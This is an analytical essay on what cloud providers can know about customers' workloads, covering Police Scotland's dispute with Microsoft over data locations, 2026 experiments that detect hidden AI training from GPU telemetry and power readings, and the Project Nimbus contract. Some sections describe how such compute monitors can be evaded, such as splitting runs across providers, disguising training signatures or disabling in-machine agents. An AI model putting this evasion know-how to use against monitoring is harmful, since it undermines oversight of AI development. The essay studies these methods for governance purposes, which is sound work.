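Police Scotland sent its first questions on 7 October 2024. Microsoft took more than a month to reply, and the police team complained the next day that the documents lacked detail. In late November the force asked for diagrams of how data moved through the content delivery network, the system of servers that Akamai helps to run. Microsoft called this information commercially sensitive. The force also asked whether all the worldwide locations on the subcontractor list applied to its data. Microsoft first declined to say, then said on a call that it could not narrow the list "at this time".

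In March 2025 Microsoft gave its fullest refusal, saying that its contracts with subcontractors, and any assessments it had made of the risks of sending data to particular countries, were confidential. It argued that Section 59 did not oblige it to disclose them and that the police could use its published information to carry out their own assessment. In May it offered a contract clause confirming that it had completed a risk assessment for transfers out of the UK under the standard terms, but the police still could not read the assessment.

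The Authority had little leverage. It wrote in its assessment that it would probably have rejected the bid if any other company had refused this information. But Police Scotland runs the Authority's computers, and forces across the UK were adopting the same Microsoft products under a national programme with negotiated discounts. The Authority doubted that another supplier could offer a similar service. It also noted that the Home Office, the ICO and other forces had used Microsoft's cloud for years without apparent trouble. It took this as evidence about the likelihood of harm, not legality.

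The ICO did not settle the matter. In May 2025 it said the Authority's assessment lacked the detail needed to judge whether the plan would break the law. According to the Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2025/26-081* (2025), the Authority sent a revised version on 1 September and the ICO replied on 7 October. Police Scotland said in August and September that it was continuing with its plans for Office 365.

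### Doesn't know, doesn't log, or won't say

The claim that Microsoft "can't say" where police data goes could mean that it doesn't know, that it keeps no record for each customer, or that it has the information and won't share it. The Authority's own assessment switches between these meanings, using "declined" in some places and "unable" in others.

The documents are strong evidence that Microsoft withheld some information it had. It refused to release its contracts with subcontractors, its risk assessments and the network diagrams, citing confidentiality.

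The claim that Microsoft keeps no record for each customer has weaker support. In *FOI 2024/25-122* (2025), the Scottish Police Authority says that Microsoft "cannot produce a list of processors for each customer" because Office 365 is so dynamic. That could mean that Microsoft never records which subcontractor handled whose data, but it could equally mean that Microsoft can't predict which subcontractor will handle it. The Authority was not yet using Office 365 in the cloud, so it was asking who would handle its files in future. A provider that gives each job to whichever engineer or server is free can't answer that in advance, even if it logs every job afterwards. As far as the released emails show, nobody asked Microsoft to trace a file that had already passed through the system.

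The claim that Microsoft doesn't know where the data goes has the least support. Sayers suspects it doesn't know exactly which customer's data goes where. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the UK government, told Computer Weekly that Microsoft must know its data flows "backwards and forwards" because it constantly balances the load among its data centres. Neither cites Microsoft's internal records. But a police email summarising Microsoft's controls on its engineers mentions approvals, time-limited keys, logging and audits. If that summary is right, Microsoft has records of at least some human access.

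Microsoft also knows where data could be processed, because it publishes the possible locations. The pages it sent to the police pointed to as many as 34 countries. Sayers found another page, missing from the site's index, on where staff with remote access work. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight* reported in September 2025 that he had counted 105 countries and 148 subcontractors. Microsoft did not contest the figures on access locations, and the Authority said that it was aware of all of them. But the list shows only the countries from which someone could open a file, so it is much less useful than a log of actual access, and almost no use to a police body trying to record each transfer.

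### What the European offers cover

In February 2025 Microsoft announced that it had completed its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Norway and Switzerland. According to the Authority's assessment, the commitment also covers automated system logs. Police Scotland asked to join, at least for technical support. Microsoft replied that only customers who had signed up from an EU or EFTA country qualified, which ruled out the UK.

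With the boundary, the police would not have needed to ask many of their questions, because their data could have been processed in fewer places. But the boundary is a promise about where processing happens, and doesn't in itself give customers a record of where each file has gone. It also doesn't stop all access from outside, since Microsoft's reply to the police linked to a page on remote access to data stored inside the boundary.

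Microsoft's October 2026 offer to have European partners oversee its engineers' access is aimed at that gap. This kind of oversight can produce a record of which engineer asked for access, when, and whether the partner agreed. It would probably miss security scans and automatic backups, because no engineer requests access for them. The record would also give the customer information about Microsoft's staff, while an outside investigator usually wants information about the customer.

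Neither offer takes Microsoft out of the reach of US law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate hearing that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities, TechCentral.ie reported. He was under oath, according to *Microsoft admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty* (Kunert, 2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits it would have to let Trump spy on EU data* adds that Carniaux and his colleague Pierre Lagarde said the company would resist unfounded demands.

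This testimony is often quoted alongside the Scottish documents, but it concerns a different meaning of "sovereignty". In Scotland the word mostly meant that data would stay in the UK, while in Paris it meant that a foreign government could not obtain the data. Microsoft could not promise that even if all the data stayed in France.

Such demands occasionally concern business customers. The Authority's assessment cites Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2024, when law enforcement agencies worldwide made 166 requests about its enterprise cloud customers. Microsoft had to disclose customer content in 27 cases, 16 of them involving US agencies. Those figures don't cover intelligence orders, and a court can forbid Microsoft to tell the customer about a request. Microsoft says Lockbox doesn't protect against law enforcement requests.

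The Authority considered holding its own encryption keys to protect against such demands. It left them with Microsoft because Police Scotland would have had to manage them, and losing them would have meant losing the data permanently. European governments also fear that the US government could order a provider to cut them off, and encryption would not prevent that.

### Location and the search for a harmful workload

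The uncertainty about where Office 365 data is processed only partly applies to AI. An email service can spread small tasks across many countries, but a large training run usually stays on one cluster, and the provider's billing records already show the region. The run's location is therefore probably among the easier facts to establish.

Knowing the location would help an investigator decide which country's courts could order the provider to preserve records and which data centre to ask about. It could also corroborate a tip, as storage in the Netherlands did for the Guardian's reporting. A log of engineers' access might lead to a witness, if an engineer had seen what the customer's system was doing while repairing it.

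An investigator can't determine a model's purpose from a server's location or bill, and would need evidence about the computation itself. The server's location is also weak evidence of where its user is, because the user may be on another continent.

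## Experiments in identifying a workload without reading it

A busy chip draws more power than an idle one, gets hotter, and exchanges data with neighbouring chips in patterns that depend on the job. Since 2022, several research groups have tested how much a provider could learn about a computation from these signs.

### What looked feasible in 2024

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles: security (protecting AI models from theft), record keeping, verification and enforcement. They rated record keeping "highly feasible" because providers already did it. They thought the usual security measures would stop opportunistic thieves but not expert government-backed hackers.

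Verification is the least settled of the four roles, and the paper divides it into several tasks. Identity checks establish who the customer is. Compute accounting estimates how many calculations the customer's chips have done. Workload classification infers what kind of job is running, such as training an AI model or using a finished model to answer questions (inference). According to the paper, identity checks are likely to work if providers are rigorous and concentrate on the few customers renting enormous clusters. Compute accounting is feasible, and classification is likely feasible for very large training and inference jobs, but a provider could not check finer details, such as which data a model learned from, without seeing the customer's code or data.

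Heim and colleagues did not back these ratings with trials on a commercial cloud. Most tests since then have examined classification. Compute accounting needs less testing because it is largely arithmetic.

### Counting calculations from the bill

A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, so that number makes a useful example. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and that a training run keeps it at 40% of that on average, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives:

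10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is 10,000 chips for about 290 days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. The provider can work out the scale of such a job from its invoices alone.

The provider has to guess the 40%. If it assumes 100% instead, it gets an upper limit on the customer's operations. A customer who has paid for fewer than about 1.16 million chip-days cannot have done 10^26 operations on those chips, provided that 10^15 is the peak for the fastest number format the chip supports. To narrow the range, the provider could measure how busy the chips were or how much data they moved. Power readings by themselves add little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that on NVIDIA's A100 chips, these readings could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's full declared capacity.

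Ten thousand chips rented for 290 days could have trained one very large model, trained a hundred small ones, or run a popular chatbot. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that any policy of reporting computing power uses it as a proxy for risk.

Suppose the customer splits the job evenly between two providers. Each sees 5,000 chips for 290 days, about 1.45 million chip-days, and calculates 5 × 10^25 operations, which is half the threshold, so neither has anything to report. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting soon becomes impractical, because each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the computation of the last, and a developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers. This is right for a run ten times the size of the threshold, but a run that only just reaches the threshold needs only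 two providers. Their other suggestion, to watch the rate of computation as well as the total, seems more useful, because a customer renting 5,000 advanced chips stands out in the first week.

Splitting used to be technically difficult as well, because the chips in a training run had to exchange results constantly. It has become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider might still notice regular traffic to another company's data centre, but would struggle to interpret it without that company's help. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers share information to find customers who split their purchases, but warned that these customers could hide behind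 shell companies. Heim and colleagues add that sharing details of clients' training runs could raise antitrust problems.

### Twenty-six kinds of AI training

The best-known public test of workload classification is *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The team released records of 3,430 jobs from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and invited others to identify them. The relevant part of the cluster had 224 servers, each with two NVIDIA V100 chips. The team ran well-known AI models on it and labelled each job with the exact model, giving 26 classes.

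Contestants have to name the model a chip is running, using about 60 seconds of readings from seven sensors. The sensors measure how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is free and how much is in use, two temperatures, and power draw.

Tang and colleagues tried several standard methods to set a baseline. The best was a random forest, a program that takes a vote among many simple decision trees. It identified the right model 93.0% of the time when the 60 seconds came from the middle of the job. With the first 60 seconds, the best method was right only about 83% of the time. The team thinks this is because a job starts by loading and preparing data, which may look much the same whichever model follows.

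These are high scores for a choice among 26 options, but every one of the jobs was AI training. The challenge measures how well a program can tell one AI model from another. It doesn't test whether the program could tell AI training from other work, such as a weather forecast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a later policy paper, says that classifiers built on such data, including MIT's, have reached 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but MIT's labelled jobs included no other kind of work.

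The conditions were also favourable, because Tang and colleagues tested the classifier only on the same models and cluster it had been trained on. The data comprised more than 17,000 recordings, with several from each job that used several chips. Tang and colleagues do not say whether recordings from one job could appear in both the training set and the test set. If they could, some test recordings may have been near-copies of training recordings.

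In 2024, Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers in these experiments had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software and only a few hardware set-ups. They also wrote that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Is this chip training a model?

The experiments of 2026 come much closer to what a regulator would want to know. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters built into NVIDIA's chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were AI training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency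 mining and idling.

The classifier distinguished training from all other work. It classified 30-second segments with 98.2% accuracy, detecting 98.9% of the training and mislabeling 3.06% of the other work as training.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier scored above 99% on each of nine GPU models when that model was left out of the training data. However, the training data probably included many of the same programs running on the other chips, so the test measured performance on new hardware more than on new workloads. Accuracy also depended heavily on variety in the training data. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

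The classifier did slightly worse on unfamiliar jobs, averaging 97.6% when the researchers held out one ordinary workload at a time. Customers may also disguise their work, and Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise. Detection averaged 92.2% for a kind of disguise that was not in the classifier's training data, but fell to between 43 and 87% for the hardest ones, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, far fewer than the thousands in a frontier training run.

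A provider might not be able to trust these counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls neither the hypervisor nor the host operating system. But on AWS, detailed GPU figures come from an agent inside the customer's machine, and a customer with something to hide could turn the agent off or make it report false numbers.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads from outside by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and sampling it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

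Training is recognisable mainly because the program updates the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks. This step probably depends more on moving data than on calculating, so the chip is briefly less active and its current changes in a distinctive way. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. Their classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises it had not been trained on. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88% until they added a rule designed for that case, which raised the figure to at least 98%. They used only one chip, an H200, so it remains to be seen whether the classifier would work on another H200, let alone a chip of a different design.

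*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling. That is probably correct for the readings on an electricity bill. Gargiulo and Kulp's result suggests that this claim is too pessimistic for very fast readings from a single chip, though 25 non-AI programs are a small sample of what runs on a large cloud. Fast readings also require a probe on every chip. An outside inspector would need access to the building, but a cloud provider already has it, so the provider's obstacle is mostly cost.

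A single meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so the rhythm would not show up in the five-minute figures that AWS supplies by default.

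All the power data in that study came from a simulation, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. In their simulated data centre, one job accounted for nine-tenths of the computing power. That may be realistic for a building that one AI company has rented, but most cloud data centres hold many tenants, so the provider would have to meter one customer's racks separately. The method detects a regular rhythm in power use, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference can produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

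### Checking what the customer declared

A provider could instead ask the customer what it intends to run and check for anything else. Heim and colleagues had suggested collecting such declarations from customers with very large clusters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one H200, using a probe to measure its current. The declared work was inference with a small language model, plus idling. Kimpson trained a program only on recordings of the current during that work, and it raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling them.

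In a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with the declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is harder to accept on a large cloud. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but if the same rate applied to each of 10,000 chips separately, the provider would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor also depends on complete recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A customer who installed new software or switched to a different model might set it off in the same way, and cloud customers often do this. The method therefore seems best suited to a customer who has agreed to run only a short list of workloads, perhaps under a treaty or a licence.

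### Why cryptocurrency mining is easier to find

Google already runs a system that looks for cryptocurrency mining on its customers' cloud machines. People who break into cloud accounts often use them for mining, because they keep the proceeds while the account's owner pays for the computing. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a company report in which 86% of compromised cloud machines were mining. Google opened the detection service to customers as a public preview on 7 February 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud protects VMs against cryptojacking with agentless threat detection service* (2022).

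Google Cloud's hypervisor includes a scanner that examines a virtual machine's memory for cryptocurrency-mining programs and certain kinds of malicious software, without installing anything inside the machine. It is on by default for customers of the premium version of Google's security service, who can turn it off. Unlike the power meters and counters, the scanner examines customer content, but only for particular kinds of program. It cannot do this on a machine that uses confidential computing, because the hypervisor can access only encrypted memory.

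Google Cloud's Chinese-language guide *使用 Virtual Machine Threat Detection* lists two findings for mining, "Hash Match" and "YARA Rule". A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of code, so a match means the machine's memory contains code Google has already catalogued. A YARA rule describes a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes or words, that occurs in a family of related programs. It can therefore detect a new version of a known mining program.

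Both methods work only on programs that somebody has already found. This is practical for mining because many intruders use the same few programs, and because finding one is enough to show what it is for. A hospital with mining software on its server also wants Google to find it, since the hospital is the victim and is paying the bill.

Most of the uses that governments and campaigners object to can't be identified from the calculations alone. A speech-recognition program does the same calculations on a bank's customer-service calls as on intercepted ones, and the army that intercepted them has not asked anyone to inspect its workload. A provider could perhaps search memory for the fingerprint of a published AI model, but it would learn only that the customer was using the model. It has no fingerprint for a model that is still in training, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Even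 a perfect version of the classifiers in the 2026 experiments would only distinguish training from inference, so a provider would still have to find out the purpose some other way.

### A thousand false alarms

Accuracy figures such as 97% or 98% can make a test seem more useful than it is, because the jobs a provider is looking for are rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are the kind it wants to find, and its test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag about 1,000 jobs by mistake and 9 or 10 correctly.

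| | Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target jobs | 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| All other jobs | 99,990 | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,010 | about 98,990 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged jobs is a real hit. With the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the test would probably catch all 10 target jobs, but it would raise about 3,060 false alarms. (A test that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate here, so accuracy is a poor way to judge it.)

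A thousand mistaken flags might be tolerable if the provider only emails each customer to ask what their job is doing. But if it suspends flagged accounts automatically, it will cut off about a thousand innocent customers to stop nine or ten guilty ones.

The provider can also use its billing records to narrow the search before it runs the test. Heim and colleagues would look only at jobs on clusters big enough to train a frontier model, which excludes the vast majority. Suppose that leaves 200 jobs, including all 10 targets. The same test then produces about two false alarms, and most of its flags are correct. This largely solves the problem for very large training runs, but it doesn't help find a harmful job that runs on a few dozen chips, because far too many innocent jobs are that size.

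Running a different test on the flagged jobs would also reduce false alarms. If the two tests made independent mistakes, a second test with the same 1% error rate would cut a thousand false alarms to about ten. But their mistakes would probably overlap, since an innocent job with unusual power use might well have unusual network traffic too. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the user can also adjust how much evidence their classifier needs before it flags a job. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a company that wants to keep its customers.

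### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers may object to these methods even if the provider never opens a file, because physical measurements can expose content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used such measurements to recover the design of an AI model, and even text that users had typed. The MIT challenge is a milder example, but anyone who can tell with 93% accuracy which of 26 designs a customer is training has learned something the customer may consider a trade secret. The concern is greater when the provider is also a competitor, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop their own AI models.

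Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine counters give no access to a model's parameters, training data or settings, and that a regulator only needs to know whether a chip is training a model. Both points are fair, but the provider would have the raw readings as well as the classifier's result, and could analyse them for other purposes. Customers would be better protected if the provider had to delete the readings once the classifier had used them.

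Customers could also object that a provider is policing them with records it collected for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues accept that this could break privacy law if the new use has no separate legal basis. They propose that contracts state clearly what the provider collects and how it uses it, that the scheme cover only the largest AI customers, and that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits would exclude nearly all customers, but providers would still monitor the largest ones whether or not they had done anything suspicious, since that is how providers would find reasonable grounds for a report.

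Reporting on foreign customers is harder to defend. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government. This might satisfy an ally, but it offers nothing to the customers who worry the United States most, those in countries it regards as rivals.

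Customers could also supply the evidence themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions proof through confidential computing, which Heim and colleagues had also found promising. A company that wants to show it has followed the rules would have good reason to provide this proof. A provider or a government would have to make it a condition of renting the chips, however, because a customer with something to hide would not volunteer it.

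## Project Nimbus: a contract that limits the provider's right to cut off service

Microsoft's contract allowed it to disable part of the Israeli defence ministry's service in 2025. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that option in 2021, when they signed the Project Nimbus contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Neither side has published the full contract. Some of its terms are known from public procurement documents or officials' on-the-record remarks, and others only from leaked documents.

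### What Israel bought, and what worried it

According to the Israeli Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender*, the project began in 2019, and Israel's Finance Ministry leads it with partners that include the Ministry of Defense and the IDF. In April 2021 the government chose AWS and Google over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The parties signed the next month. Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) described the customers as the public sector and the military.

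News reports usually value the contract at $1.2 billion (4 billion shekels), but Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021) gave that sum as the initial investment in data centres in Israel, and valued the whole project only at "more than $1 billion". The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) cites an internal estimate that Google would earn $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private Israeli companies from the same data centre. The contract runs for seven years at first, and according to another internal Google report, Israel can extend it to as many as 23.

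Nimbus's users include the army and the Israel Land Authority, which also distributes land in the occupied West Bank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services* lists bodies that must use Nimbus, including the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and the Settlement Division, which works to expand West Bank settlements.

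A government that moves its central bank and airports onto foreign companies' machines has good reason to worry about losing access to those machines. AWS's ordinary agreement lets it end a customer's service for any reason with 30 days' notice. Israeli officials feared that the companies might withdraw under pressure from employees or shareholders, or that a foreign court might order them to. The first fear had some basis. Jewish employees of Google had asked its chief executive to review contracts with institutions that support violations of Palestinian rights, Communications Today reported, the week before Israeli officials briefed reporters on the deal. The officials thought lawsuits abroad were unlikely at the time, but they drafted the contract to protect Israel against them.

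### The bar on suspending service

At that briefing, reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, whether the companies could shut down their services. Data Center Dynamics' *Israel government says AWS and Google can't boycott Nimbus project* quotes him as replying, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Communications Today reports that the contracts also forbid the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. That would rule out a partial cut-off like Microsoft's.

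Ganz spoke on the record for the customer, so his statement is better evidence than an anonymous leak. The details come from Finance Ministry documents that the Guardian obtained, including a finalised version of the contract. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on them in October 2025, in an article that The Wire also ran as *No restrictions and a secret wink*. According to the documents, the bar on cutting off service applies even if Israel's use breaks the companies' terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that violated it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties, though the article gives no figure.

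The contract may contain unreported exceptions. A provider normally needs to be able to isolate a hacked machine within minutes, and a government that cares about security would probably want the provider to have that ability.

### What remains of the acceptable use policies

Google has repeatedly said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. A 63-page overview of the contract on Israel's public procurement website contradicts at least part of this. The overview says that the government has adjusted the companies' service agreements and that only the adjusted terms apply, as The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) pointed out. A related document covers the marketplace where ministries buy other companies' software through Google, and rules out any restrictions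 on those services, "including 'permitted use' rules". The Finance Ministry refuses to release the adjusted terms, which it calls confidential.

The leaked papers reveal some of what the ministry withholds. In its analysis of the deal, the Finance Ministry says Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a later government memo, the companies agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract.

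Google's statement could still be true in a narrow sense, because Israel may have accepted Google's rules without accepting the usual means of enforcing them. According to one of Google's internal reports, Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy, but any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the customer's favour. The policy forbids violating other people's legal rights. If Israeli law determines what those rights are, surveillance authorised by an Israeli military order may not count as a violation. Even if it did, Google would have no right to suspend the service.

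### The coded payments

According to the leaked documents, Israel required Google and Amazon to reveal when a foreign order had made them hand over its data in secret. They would do this by making a small payment, which the contract calls "special compensation".

The company identifies the country by paying a four-digit sum in shekels, made by adding zeros to the end of the country's international dialling code. The United States has the code +1, so a secret handover to American authorities would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels. For Italy, at +39, the payment would be 3,900 shekels. If the company concludes that the court's order forbids even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), and Israel then learns that a handover has taken place but not which country received the data.

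The payment is due within 24 hours of the transfer, so Israel would find out too late to contest the demand in court. It could still protest through diplomatic channels, work out what the foreign investigators had seen, or warn the officials concerned.

Only the leaked documents support this account. Neither Google nor Amazon answered when the reporters asked whether it had ever used the code.

### What Google's staff expected

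In December 2020 a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives in an email obtained by The Intercept that if the company won Project Nimbus, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that the government could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue it for damages.

A confidential Google report in January 2021, three months before the award, concluded that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its services. The report also concluded that Google could not restrict which services and information the government moved to the cloud, including those of the defence ministry and the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. Google's staff wrote that its services could be linked to human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank". They recommended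 seeking further assurances from Israel, but The Intercept could not establish whether Google got any.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to examine the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. Google could have insisted on this before it bid, at the risk of losing the contract. Doing so afterwards would have been much harder because, according to the public overview, the government can use anything in the supplier's catalogue. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry, had access to Google Cloud's full set of AI tools.

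Google would also set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government they could not share with the rest of the company. Microsoft had a similar difficulty with cleared staff in Israel.

Microsoft also has limited visibility into what its customers do, but it could still act once journalists had supplied the facts. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google would have to keep serving a customer even if a newspaper published a complete account of that customer's misuse.

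### The replies

Google did not answer The Intercept's detailed questions about its internal reports but repeated an earlier statement that it had been "very clear" about the contract and the policies governing it. It has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The internal reports partly support this, because they describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work and a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, as covering classified work. However, unclassified work for the defence ministry and the Shin Bet is still work for the military and an intelligence service.

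Google declined to tell the Guardian and its partners which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations to the United States or any other country. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duty to keep binding orders confidential. Israel's Finance Ministry would not disclose the contract's terms, but said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital interests. It called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law baseless.

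None of the three denied outright that the payment clause exists. Amazon's statement is about its processes, and a company could agree to such a clause without building a process to carry it out, perhaps because it expected never to need one. If that happened here, neither company intends to keep its promise to Israel.

### What would override the contract

Suppose Google, under pressure from its staff, disabled an Israeli intelligence unit's storage. Google's lawyers had noted that Israeli law and courts would govern the contract, so the government would presumably ask a court there for the penalties and an order restoring the service. Google has data centres and employees in Israel, so it could not easily ignore the court's ruling. The unit's breach of Google's policies would be a weak defence, since the contract reportedly denies Google the right to suspend service on that ground. The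 clause therefore gives Israel strong protection against a voluntary cut-off.

The contract would give far less protection against an order from the US government. US sanctions orders normally apply regardless of existing contracts, and wilfully breaking them is a crime. The law behind most of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, also protects companies from liability in US courts for what they do in good faith to comply. A contract cannot release a company from export controls either. An Israeli court might still award penalties, unless the contract or Israeli law excuses a company when foreign law prevents it from meeting its obligations. But Google and Amazon would almost certainly rather pay Israel than defy the US government. The contract would make obeying such an order more expensive without preventing it. The US government is unlikely to order companies to stop serving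 an ally's government. A US prosecutor's demand for particular files is less improbable.

In the leaked documents, Israeli officials noted that their demands about American orders "might collide" with US law, leaving the companies to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. The contract requires Google to reject, appeal and resist foreign governments' requests for access, and to consult Israel, sometimes obtaining its approval, before responding. Appealing is lawful, and cloud providers often promise customers they will do it. But Google staff recognised in an internal report that waiting for Israel's approval after losing an appeal could put the company in breach of a court order.

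The coded payments look even harder to defend. Former US prosecutors and other lawyers told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and could violate a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Some experts thought it might satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit. Even that seems generous, because an order that forbids a company to reveal a handover by any means also forbids a payment whose meaning both sides agreed on in advance. The 100,000-shekel payment has the same problem, because it still reveals to Israel that a secret handover took place.

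European courts probably have less power over Nimbus than over Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, because the unit's archive was in the Netherlands and Nimbus keeps its data in Israel. A European judge could fine a company's local subsidiary under the supply-chain laws that worried Israeli officials, but might struggle to stop the subsidiary's American parent from running servers in Israel.

The contract also does not prevent lawsuits by people who are not parties to it. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a plaintiff might have a case by showing that Google knew, or should have known, of the risk that its software would be used in serious abuses. Google's January 2021 report would be useful evidence of that. Having no right to cut off service would be a weak defense, because Google gave up that right after its own staff had described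 the danger. Such a lawsuit would still be unlikely to succeed, because courts have almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible for what an army does, and American courts have narrowed the main route for claims by foreigners.

### Why Israel could get these terms

Israel asked for the controls before it had chosen a supplier. Du Boulay wrote that Google believed Nimbus was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world. Five companies were competing, so any bidder that refused a term risked losing to one that accepted it. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the controls. Israel could also promise demand, because it can order public bodies to use the winners. A start-up that rents one server has nothing comparable to offer. It accepts the standard agreement when it opens its account, and if it objects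 to the suspension clause, the provider loses very little by turning it away.

Not every public body can get such terms. Police Scotland had no realistic alternative to Microsoft and could not even get a network diagram from the company.

There is a reasonable case for a no-suspension clause in government contracts for essential civilian services. Citizens who depend on a tax office or a hospital should not lose its services because a foreign company's shareholders are angry. Israel could have limited the clause to such services, but the reported terms also cover military and intelligence agencies, where the case for letting a supplier refuse is strongest.

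### New reporting on Amazon in 2026

Public pressure on both companies has continued. In June 2026 many students walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over the company's business with Israel, according to Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026). In November the Guardian published documents showing that the Israeli army moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by face recognition, as Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reported. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) added that the army used Amazon's own face-recognition technology and had told the company what it was doing.

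In 2025 Amazon said that it does not "have visibility into" its customers' workloads. Even if its systems don't record what a customer is doing, Amazon could still know if the customer told it, as Sigmalive reported. But if the army bought these services through Nimbus, as seems likely, the reported contract would not allow Amazon to withdraw them, whatever it knew.

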